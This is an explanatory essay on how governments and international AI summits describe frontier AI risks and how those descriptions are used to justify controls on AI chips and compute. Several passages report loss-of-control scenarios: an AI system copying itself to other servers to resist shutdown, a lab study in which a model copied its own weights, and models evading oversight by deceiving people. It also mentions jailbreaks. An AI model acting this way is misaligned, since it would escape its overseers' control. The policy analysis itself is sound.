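# How governments describe frontier AI risks and use them to justify controls on computing power

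## Frontier AI, computing power and the international summits

Governments use the term "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Since 2023 they have described these models as a possible source of catastrophe, often in papers prepared for a series of international summits. At about the same time, they have introduced rules and programmes for computing power that determine who may buy the chips these models need, who must report using them and who gets them at public expense. Officials often present these measures as a response to the risks. But the measures also help states compete with each other and support domestic industry, and official texts seldom distinguish between these purposes.

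### What counts as frontier AI

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short UK government guide to the first summit, defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A chatbot that translates, drafts letters and writes code is general-purpose, unlike a narrow program that only plays chess. In late 2023 the definition covered mainly large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, according to *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit.

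Because the definition uses the word "today's", it sets no fixed level of ability. The frontier moves whenever a developer builds something better, and a model can drop out of the category without changing. This is fine for a summit agenda but awkward for a law, because a developer needs to know in advance whether the law applies. That is partly why counting computing power is an appealing alternative.

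### Compute, chips and training runs

People in the field shorten "computing power" to "compute", and they use the word in two senses: the hardware itself, and the number of operations the hardware performs. The unit for the second sense is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. (Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second. A training run has a total, and the two differ as miles differ from miles per hour.)

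Developers need compute for training and inference. In training, they feed a model huge amounts of text or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Inference means running the finished model, for example when someone asks it to plan a trip. The UK government noted that pre-training, the first and longest part of training, took the vast majority of the compute in 2023. The balance has since shifted somewhat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now also improve results by letting a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more compute at inference.

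Most of this work runs on AI chips. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit AI because they do many calculations at once. Google makes its own alternative, the tensor processing unit.

Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to finish such a run. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need around 11,600 of these chips at full speed, and in practice two or three times as many, since chips are idle much of the time while data reaches them. This is consistent with the real runs Bengio and colleagues describe, which last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

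Developers typically concentrate their chips in large data centres because chips training the same model need to exchange data quickly, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Each chip processes a share of the data and computes corrections to the model's weights, and the chips must pool their corrections before they can continue. They do this over and over, so on slow links between distant sites they would sit idle for much of the training run.

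The constraint is loosening a little. Engineers have become better at spreading training across sites, and developers can get good results from far less hardware through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues conclude that many AI projects now depend less on large central facilities. That does not necessarily include the most compute-intensive models, whose compute has risen about fivefold a year.

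Developers pay for all this because performance improves predictably with scale, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. Given an amount of compute and data, researchers can forecast fairly well how accurately a language model will predict the next word, but not which particular abilities will come with that accuracy. The UK government emphasised this gap in 2023 because the unforeseen abilities might include dangerous ones. Costs have also risen. In 2023 the UK government put the total cost of developing a leading model in the tens of millions of pounds; by early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the compute for one frontier training run at about $500 million. The case for governing the hardware starts from the fact that few organisations can spend that much and the hardware is hard to hide.

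### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse, one of the two categories of risk the UK government chose for the first summit, is deliberate harm by people using AI. The standard example is a novice who follows a model's instructions to produce a dangerous pathogen. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help towards making a biological weapon.

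Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. The UK described the risk only vaguely in 2023, referring to advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". Bengio and colleagues define it more exactly, as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For example, an AI system might copy itself to servers elsewhere and keep running after its operators try to shut it down. In at least one staged laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not cause a real loss of control. Experts disagree widely about the future. Some find the scenario implausible, while others think it could end in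 human extinction.

Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since a person could instruct an AI system to escape its overseers, but the difference still matters for chip policy. A government worried about misuse has to consider everyone who might obtain a capable model. If it worries about loss of control, it has to start with whoever trains the most powerful models, which may well be companies in its own country.

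### The summits

The UK convened the first summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint declaration there, which the UK government (2023) announced on the opening day. South Korea and France were already set to host the next two summits.

| Summit | Place and host | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 |
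| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul, South Korea | May 2024 |
| AI Action Summit | Paris, France | February 2025 |
| India AI Impact Summit | New Delhi, India | February 2026 |
| Geneva AI Summit | Geneva, Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 |

India scheduled its summit for 16 to 20 February, according to Rediff's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). At that summit, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced Geneva as the next venue, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications, in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), gives the Geneva summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and only the first summit in the series had "safety" in its title.

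### What the summit documents are worth

None of the papers that surround a summit is law, and a reader can infer quite different things from each kind.

As host, the UK published a discussion paper on AI risks a week before the Bletchley summit, with a notice that it "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government). The government also published an annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), marked "Not a statement of government policy". A passage in such a paper is good evidence of what officials thought worth discussing, but not of what ministers had decided.

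A joint declaration carries more weight, because governments agree its wording. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They used verbs such as "affirm" and "resolve", but they made a political commitment rather than a treaty, with no deadlines or penalties and with room for approaches that differ with national circumstances and law. The declaration doesn't mention chips or computing power, so a government that cites it in support of a chip control is making that connection itself.

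The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is the host's account of what people said. The UK issued it "in their capacity as Chair" and included some of its own priorities. Much of it is phrased as "it was suggested that", which shows only that someone at the summit proposed the idea. One such suggestion was that in certain circumstances developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it. The summary includes a remark by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that better chips and more computing power were driving AI's progress, and a request from some participants for wider access to compute. Its list of more ambitious policies for later summits has no proposal to restrict compute.

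Smaller groups sometimes go further than the full meeting. In *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government, which hosted the summit, recorded that ten countries, the European Union and ten companies backed a plan for governments and developers to work together on safety testing. China did not back the plan, although it had agreed to the declaration the day before.

Ministers at Bletchley supported the idea of an independent scientific review of the evidence, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a prize-winning computer scientist, to lead it. The 2026 edition of the resulting report drew on more than 100 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report's authority rests on its evidence. Its writers had full discretion over the content, and it states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported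 it. Because the report makes no specific policy recommendations, a minister can fairly cite it to show that a risk exists, but any conclusion that a chip control is the right response is the minister's own.

### How an export control works

Export controls, by contrast, are law, and companies that break them face penalties. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

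BIS keeps a list of controlled items and describes each by its technical properties, so that a manufacturer cannot escape the controls by renaming a product. The entry for advanced chips, 3A090, uses a score called total processing performance, which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

Exporters can still sell a listed chip, but they need a licence to send it to certain countries or customers. BIS decides on each application together with other agencies, under a published review policy. If the policy sets a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. If it calls for case-by-case review, officials have no default answer and weigh each application on its facts, and they may still refuse it.

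The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because it reasoned that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. The change took effect when it was published on 15 January 2026, and the law did not require BIS to consult the public first.

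How an export application was reviewed depended on the route and the buyer as well as the chip. An application to ship an H200 from the United States to a customer in China could get case-by-case review if the exporter certified several conditions, including that an independent American laboratory would test the shipment. If the exporter neither provided the certification nor committed to provide it before export, the application faced the presumption of denial. The same presumption applied to sending the chip to China from a third country, or to a Chinese-owned company's data centre outside China.

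### Safety, national security and economic reasons

Governments give three kinds of reason for controls like these, but the terms they use do not help distinguish them. In 2023 the UK government acknowledged that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition and took it to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, a definition broad enough to cover almost any motive. A narrower test for each kind of reason is more useful.

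- A reason concerns safety if it would apply just as much to a dangerous model built by the government's own companies or its allies.
- A reason concerns national security if it depends on which country or group gains the capability, and would fall away if that party were a trusted ally.
- A reason is economic if it would survive even if the chips endangered nobody, because its object is sales, jobs, domestic supply or an industrial lead.

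Biological weapons show why the tests have to be based on a government's reason for controls, not on the harm it fears. A government may fear that any capable model could help any novice make a pathogen. This is a safety reason, and it applies to models trained at home too. The same government may fear that a particular hostile state will use AI in its weapons programme, which is a national security reason and does not apply to domestic developers.

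The January 2026 rule mixes security and economic reasons in this way. BIS justified it by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", a phrase that covers both military and commercial advantage. The rule required Chinese buyers to screen remote users of the chips to keep out barred parties, which counts as a national security reason under the test above. It also required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay any order from a customer in the United States. BIS said this condition protected national security too, but it counts as economic under the test, because a promise to serve domestic buyers first would make sense for any scarce product. BIS gave no safety reason when it explained the change.

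## How the UK described frontier risks before the 2023 summit

Unlike BIS in January 2026, the UK made lengthy arguments based on safety in October 2023, when it published the discussion paper *Frontier AI* and two annexes. Ministers and summit chairs soon repeated many of the papers' claims, sometimes almost word for word, but often left out the doubts officials had expressed about them.

The main paper surveys published research. Eight outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, commented on it, but the UK government warned that the paper did not represent their views. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, wrote Annex A after consulting more than 50 experts, including staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* draws partly on intelligence assessments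 and covers a much shorter period.

In the main paper, officials said that they had concentrated on evidence for the risks and that some experts thought the risks were overstated. Concentrating on that evidence was reasonable for a paper meant to start a discussion, but it makes the paper a poor guide to how likely the harms are. Officials also named an "overarching risk" that people would lose trust in AI and so never get its benefits. A government could worry about this even if AI were harmless and people merely disliked it, so it is closer to an economic concern than a safety one.

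### Why officials thought frontier models hard to make safe

Before listing any harms, officials described conditions that could make many different harms worse, which they called cross-cutting risk factors.

Several technical problems make it hard to ensure that frontier AI models are safe. People can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, so its developer can't test every use in advance. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users get round the training with "jailbreaks", which can be as simple as telling the model to begin its answer by agreeing. Developers also can't write down in code exactly what they want a model to do, so they train it to score well on measures derived from human preferences, which only approximate what people want. Inspecting the finished model doesn't help much, because it consists of hundreds of billions of numbers that don't correspond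 neatly to ideas a person would recognise. In 2023 researchers could explain only a small fraction of the behaviour of toy models. Developers therefore had to rely on testing by trial, and there were no agreed standards for the tests.

Other factors concern what happens after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor customers for misuse and withdraw their access. It can't take back an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads one can cheaply retrain it to remove the safety features. Thieves who copied a closed model's weights could do much the same, and officials thought developers would need to spend far more on security to keep out the best-resourced attackers.

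The other problems officials listed are economic. A developer bears only part of the harm its model does, much as a factory bears only part of the harm from its carbon emissions, so it has too little incentive to prevent it. Competition makes this worse, since a company that pauses for safety work may fall behind one that doesn't. Officials also listed market concentration, which they attributed partly to the leading companies' better access to computing resources. Treating concentration as a problem is in tension with the case for governing hardware, which depends on there being few large buyers of compute.

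### Societal harms

The UK government put societal harms first among the risks and discussed three such harms. Models can flood public debate with convincing falsehoods, and 30% of British adults who go online already don't know or don't consider whether what they read is true, according to the broadcasting regulator Ofcom. Models may also displace workers, and those in information technology, finance and law are the most exposed. Finally, models reproduce prejudices in their training data. Deleting race or gender from the data has generally not fixed this, because a model can infer both from names and places.

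### Biological and chemical weapons

Officials tried to separate what models could already do from what they might do later when describing misuse and loss of control. The capabilities they listed for 2023 in biology and chemistry were fairly modest. Models could answer a user's own scientific questions and give instructions for laboratory work, and studies had found that they might explain how to acquire biological and chemical materials. They had some ability to design experiments and work out why one had failed, and they performed better when researchers connected them to web search and specialist software. Researchers had also let models direct laboratory robots.

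Officials were also concerned about biological design tools, narrower AI systems that can, for example, propose new proteins. Many of these tools are open source, which makes them hard to safeguard, and a chatbot could let people without the usual training use them.

Future models would probably know more, reason better and plan more complex work. Some experts expected them to explain experiments with images and video, which would be easier to follow than text.

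But officials cautioned that it was unclear whether a model helped anyone more than existing tools such as web search, because studies had not yet controlled for what those tools already provide. A model that recites dangerous information may add nothing to what people can find with a search engine. To test this, researchers would need to give one group a model and a similar group only a search engine, then compare how far each got. The UK government recorded that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, and judged the effect of current systems "still limited", with significant barriers to new laboratory work.

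In Annex B, the UK government identified some of those barriers. An attacker would still need components, equipment and tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by doing the work. These barriers had been falling, and AI might make them fall faster. But officials thought dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly still hamper sophisticated physical attacks through 2025.

### Cyberattack

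The papers were less tentative about cyberattacks, which don't require a laboratory. Annex B ranked digital risks as the most likely to occur by 2025 and the most damaging.

Models in 2023 could suggest attack techniques, criticise a plan and gather information about a target. They saved skilled attackers time, for instance by helping to write viruses that keep changing to avoid detection. Criminals were already using AI for scams, sending personalised messages and imitating the voices of people their victims trusted. Officials thought models gave attackers only limited help because the models' answers were often false or useless. They expected this help to grow as models improved, until AI systems might carry out attacks by themselves, faster than human defenders could respond.

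Defenders can use the same technology to spot unusual activity and scan software for flaws. The UK government thought defence might lag at first, since finding and repairing flaws could require much more capable models than existed in 2023. It did not predict whether attackers or defenders would eventually have the advantage.

In Annex B, officials assessed that generative AI was "unlikely" to fully automate computer hacking by 2025, then about two years away. Readers could easily take this to mean a smaller chance than officials intended, because the annex defines "unlikely" as a probability of 25% to 35%. On the same scale, "highly unlikely" means 10% to 20%, and "remote chance" means 5% or less.

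Annex B leaves out military uses of AI. The UK government's press release accompanying the papers, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, likewise described the summit's concern as misuse by non-state actors. This limits how far the papers can support chip controls. A government that wants to keep chips from another country's armed forces needs some assessment of what those forces could do with them, and the papers don't contain one.

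### Loss of control

The UK government described two ways in which people might lose control. In one, organisations give it away by handing decisions to AI systems, because the systems are cheaper or more effective and because competition pushes them to. People come to rely on systems they don't understand, and the decisions become harder to take back as the economy grows around those systems. This can happen without anyone intending it or any AI system resisting.

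In the other scenario, an AI system acts to reduce human control. This requires both a disposition to do so and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. A person could create the disposition, such as a terrorist who gives a system the goal of preserving itself. Faulty training could also create it by leaving a system with a goal its developers never intended. Even if that goal had nothing to do with power, a system that pursued it consistently might come to resist control, because many goals are easier to achieve with more influence and fewer people able to interfere.

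Officials pointed to early signs of three capabilities: manipulation, cyber offence and autonomous replication. In an online study on manipulation, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one view, and participants moved towards that view. Cyber offence could give a system access to money or more computers. Autonomous replication means that a system copies itself and keeps itself running. No system could do this in 2023, but agents had managed some of the relevant tasks.

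Shifting people's opinions in an online study is weak evidence that AI could seize a bank or a weapons system. Officials called catastrophic loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and acknowledged that AI capabilities at the time posed no significant risk of this kind.

The most widely repeated sentence comes from Annex A, where the UK government wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts thought this very unlikely, with few plausible routes to it. A system would need to gain control over something like weapons or finance, and then defeat every attempt to stop it.

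The claim that this risk can't be ruled out is weaker than it sounds, because the same is true of many other risks. Officials attached no probability to it, although Annex B included a numerical scale for doing so. To base a policy on the claim, a minister would also need a view on how much to spend or forbid to avoid a harm of unknown likelihood, and the papers don't contain one.

Experts disagreed just as widely about timing. Those who spoke to the Government Office for Science gave dates from 2025 to 2070 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level in most mental tasks, or said it would never arrive. Officials noted that many who expected it soon had a commercial interest in it. The main paper cites surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher gave more than a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, but at most a fifth of those invited responded.

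### Five scenarios for 2030

Because the experts disagreed so much, the Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), which the government added to the papers as Annex C in April 2025, gives longer versions and scores each from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on several scales. The last column below draws on the shorter versions in Annex A.

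| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Global cooperation | Part played by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 1 | A chip shortage slows the large laboratories; open-source developers make the breakthrough with less compute |
| AI disrupts the workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | Data centres are scarce, so laboratories turn to narrower systems that need less compute |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 2 | None |
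| Advanced AI on a knife edge | 5 | 4 | 2 | A large company uses vast compute to build a system it calls AGI |
| AI disappoints | 1 | 4 | 3 | None; a shortage of good data slows progress |

The Government Office for Science started with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. It discarded incoherent combinations until 13 remained, and experts voted for the final five scenarios (*AI Scenarios 2030*, 2026). The office left out any new government action so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios. It also deliberately left out mostly benign futures, so the fact that all five are unpleasant is not evidence that an unpleasant future is likely.

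The scenarios show what officials found plausible about compute. In the scenario with the worst safety score, a shortage of chips makes little difference because open-source developers combine existing systems and tools into powerful autonomous agents. By 2030, terrorist groups are trying to use these agents to develop biological weapons. In the knife-edge scenario, the worry is a single company with enormous resources whose system might evade its safeguards. A government that monitored large training runs would have early warning of that company's system but could easily miss the open-source developers.

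### What the papers said about compute

The UK government discussed compute mainly to explain AI progress. The amount used to train AI systems had grown 55-million-fold in a decade, or roughly sixfold every year. Most of the growth came from developers tripling their spending on compute each year, and some came from better hardware, which cut the price of a given amount of compute by about 30% a year.

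Over the same period, better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given result each year. If that continued, a developer could match today's result in three years with about an eighth of the compute. This complicates any rule that relies on a fixed amount of compute.

Developers can also improve a model after training. They can word requests better, for example by telling the model to reason step by step, or connect it to a calculator or a web browser. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small, well-chosen set of data. They can also write software, known as a scaffold, that has the model plan a task and carry it out one step at a time. Because none of this takes much compute, officials concluded that a wide range of people could do it if they had access to a trained model.

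The remark that compute "might not be a binding constraint", meaning a limit that actually holds progress back, comes from a passage about whether AI could keep advancing at the same pace after 2030. Officials estimated that, on past trends, a single training run would come to cost hundreds of billions of pounds. (A footnote starts from $50 million for GPT-4 and triples it every year for seven years to reach $150 billion, but the correct result is about $110 billion.) Better algorithms might lower the cost enough for progress to continue anyway. Officials were forecasting technical progress, not assessing whether a government could slow AI by restricting chips, though anyone who proposes such restrictions also has to consider that better algorithms might let progress continue.

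Annex A gives slightly more weight to compute as a limit. The experts consulted didn't expect it to limit the next generation of models, but they thought it could matter over time. The UK government noted that only a few suppliers make the necessary chips and that disruption was a real risk. It also said that an average academic group couldn't afford the compute even to run or adapt an open-source model.

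The annex mentions compute policy twice. It lists "limits on trade in AI-related hardware" among the geopolitical conditions that would affect whether countries could agree on managing the risks. Officials thus treated trade limits as background to safety policy, not as a safety measure. They also included a duty to report the training of large-scale models in a short list of possible non-technical mitigations. This duty would let a government see large training runs without restricting them.

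The main paper's conclusion calls for more research, a shared understanding of the risks and continued international work. It proposes no controls on compute, but this omission has limited significance because officials had said they were not writing policy.

### From the papers to the summit

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) introduced the papers to the public on 26 October as "a stark warning". He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and could help terrorists and criminals. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could completely lose control of AI through "super intelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. He kept the papers' main qualification about this last risk, telling his audience that some experts thought it would never happen and that nobody should lose sleep over it. But he left out their qualification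 about weapons, which was that nobody yet knew whether a model was more useful than a search engine.

After warning of risks that included extinction, Sunak said in the same speech that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test models. He also promised almost a billion pounds for a supercomputer to widen access to compute, partly for the economic purpose of attracting entrepreneurs to build their businesses in the UK.

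On 1 November, the summit's first day, delegates discussed the risks in groups. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) briefly summarises eight of these roundtables. The group led by François-Philippe Champagne, a Canadian minister, was firmer on misuse than the discussion paper. According to its summary, which cites no new evidence for the claim, the latest models already made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out attacks, including the design of biological or chemical weapons.

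The group on loss of control, under the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, repeated Annex A's sentence about insufficient evidence almost unchanged in its summary. Annex A also reported that many experts thought the risk very unlikely, but the group instead called it "an active discussion among AI researchers". The group went further than any of the UK's papers on what to do, suggesting that greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable. It recognised that this would depend on whether governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round the rules. Controls on chips are one possible way to do that, but the summary doesn't mention them.

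The declaration published the same day is milder. Governments named "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. This follows the discussion paper quite closely, including its explanation that such risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. The declaration drops extinction and existential threats, along with any explicit mention of weapons. The UK government and the other participants also resolved to support an international network for research on frontier AI safety. The call for research is probably the part of the discussion paper that the declaration preserved best.

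Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, claimed the next day that the world had lacked a shared understanding of the risks until that week. Governments had agreed on a list of risks, but the declaration doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so it resolved none of the disagreements that officials had recorded in October.

The participants at Bletchley who asked for wider access to compute gave safety as one reason. According to the UK government's summary as chair, they ranked access to compute and data among the things most critical to achieving AI safety.

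### The objection that the summit neglected present harms

Many people thought the government was focusing on the wrong risks. In the weeks before the summit, officials held or joined a series of events with businesses, academics and charities. The UK government reported that participants broadly accepted the frontier risks but also raised deepfakes, online abuse, financial crime, discrimination and lost jobs. Most of these don't require a frontier model. A fraudster can clone a voice with ordinary software, and a biased hiring program harms applicants however little compute was used to build it.

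Critics outside those events were blunter. In *Government*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Gill and Shepley (2023) argued that ministers should give much more attention to preparing the UK for AI, while the summit would focus on international risk. The Morning Star's *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023) reported that unions and experts had warned that Sunak's light-touch approach was failing to protect workers from exploitation. Some delegates at Bletchley broadly agreed with the critics. According to the UK government's record, the group on AI's place in society, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, described known societal risks as "an existential threat to democracy".

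The government had partly anticipated the objection that attention to loss of control distracts from societal harms. Its discussion paper mentions this view and gives a whole part to those harms. In Annex A, the government argued that future risks will include more severe versions of today's, so measures against present harms are good preparation for some of the later ones. It conceded that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

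This reply works well for some harms. Better methods for testing a model for bias may also help to test it for dangerous knowledge, and a government that learns to deal with AI-written scams will be better prepared when the scams improve. It works less well for others, because protecting workers from an unfair scheduling program does very little to stop an AI system from copying itself to another server, and vice versa. A government with limited staff and money eventually has to choose between them. The reply also doesn't address the unions' complaint about the absence of rules, since a minister can accept all of Annex A and still decline to regulate, as Sunak did in his speech.

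The objection matters for compute policy because controls on the largest training runs, even if they reduced the risk of losing control of AI, would do little about voice cloning or biased hiring. The systems responsible for those harms are often small and already in use.

### What events have overtaken

Some of the 2023 papers' descriptions of what AI could do are now badly out of date. Officials wrote that AI agents struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops, and the roundtable on loss of control found it somewhat reassuring that models generally failed when asked to plan over time. By June 2026 the Government Office for Science was describing systems that operate with high autonomy and surpass experts in certain domains. It cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time.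 The longest such tasks took people about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. The office cautioned that this didn't imply the same autonomy in other kinds of work.

The judgement that models had only a limited effect on biological and chemical risks is also out of date. The office wrote in 2026 that AI systems had crossed critical thresholds for severe misuse during 2025. This is a somewhat stronger claim than several developers had made. They had said only that they couldn't rule out meaningful help to a novice.

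The office also changed how it described the worst outcomes. In 2023 it found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat. In 2026 one of its key findings was that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". It still declined to estimate how likely any of its scenarios was.

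## How later hosts and the largest AI powers described the risks

British officials became more willing to write about existential harm between 2023 and 2026, but the governments that met at the later summits wrote about it less. In Seoul, ministers described two severe risks more precisely than the Bletchley declaration had. In New Delhi, less than two years later, governments endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". They focused instead on how more countries could get a share of AI and the resources behind it.

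The table compares the summit texts on four points. The last row covers only the Swiss government's outline for the Geneva summit, which hasn't happened yet, so any declaration made there may differ considerably.

| Text | Harm named | Who or what causes it | How certain | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration by leaders, May 2024 | A "broad range of risks", none specified | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned |
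| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Non-state actors with a model's help; the model itself | Possible; more data needed | A good to share, as "AI-related resources" |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | "Severe risks", which each company defines | Use and misuse of the companies' own models | For each company to assess | Not mentioned |
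| Paris statement, February 2025 | Digital divides, energy use, damage to reliable information | Unequal access and the spread of AI | Treated as present problems | A good to share |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None; only "potential security aspects" | Not stated | Not stated | A good to share, as "AI resources" |
| Swiss outline for Geneva, August 2026 | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned |

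None of these texts describes compute as a strategic asset or as something to keep from dangerous users. Where they mention access to compute, they present it as something more people should have. An official defending a chip control could quote the Seoul ministers on biological weapons, but would need another source to support restricting chips.

### Severe risks at Seoul

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) brings together three texts that governments agreed in Seoul. Leaders representing ten countries and the European Union agreed a declaration and an annex on safety research. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed a longer statement.

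The leaders kept to general terms and treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". The ministers were much more specific. The cases they counted as severe included a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The Bletchley declaration had mentioned biotechnology but not weapons. The word "meaningfully" is also relevant to the doubt British officials raised in 2023 about whether a model helps more than a search engine does.

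Like the British papers, the ministers' statement covers non-state actors, such as a terrorist group, but not a hostile government's weapons laboratory. On states, the ministers only affirmed the importance of following international law, including the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons.

The other severe case is a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". It might bypass its safeguards, deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without permission. British officials had argued in 2023 that a system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed. The ministers' wording sets a lower threshold, since either could be enough. That threshold is probably practical, because testers can usually measure what a model can do more easily than what it would do unobserved.

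Ministers wrote that such models "could" pose severe risks and gave no probabilities. They wanted more data, particularly on highly autonomous systems, but accepted the need to prevent the misuse or misalignment of these systems without waiting for that data.

They also planned to identify thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. The UK government, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the summit's statement contains no thresholds.

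The only chips the Seoul ministers mentioned were low-power ones, which they recommended for saving energy. They also promised easier access to AI-related resources for small companies, universities and "even individuals". They put this promise under innovation, whereas the participants at Bletchley who asked for wider access to compute had given safety as a reason.

### What the companies promised

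Sixteen companies made separate commitments on the first day in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. China's government did not sign the ministerial statement, so a Chinese company accepted a more specific text on severe risks than its own government did. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

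Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company would set the threshold at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable", give examples, and explain what it would do as a model approached that threshold. "In the extreme", the companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below the threshold, according to the copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

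No government promised anything as strong as the companies' commitments at any of the summits. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. Governments may contribute "as appropriate", and a company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty. In the British announcement, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

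Companies did act on part of the promise. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks are evidence that the companies have procedures, but not that the procedures would stop a profitable release.

The companies could define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Compute isn't on the list, although "other relevant risk factors" leaves room for it. The companies concentrated on a later stage than training, promising to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft. This makes sense if the danger lies in what a finished model can do. A government that counts training operations is using a cruder measure, but one it can check before the model exists.

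### Paris and the two refusals

France had different priorities as host. In Paris, 60 countries signed a statement that included pledges to widen access to AI, reduce digital divides and make AI sustainable, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. (The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, counted 61 countries and regional blocs.) China and India signed. The version of the statement on the Canadian Prime Minister's website emphasises open AI models and a human rights-based approach to AI.

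The signatories praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and promised to keep working on AI's threat to reliable information. They didn't mention weapons or loss of control. For the first time at one of these summits, they discussed how much energy AI uses. Unlike the Seoul risks, energy use grows with the amount of computing, regardless of who does it or why. A harmless chatbot with a hundred million users may consume far more electricity than a model that somebody misuses once.

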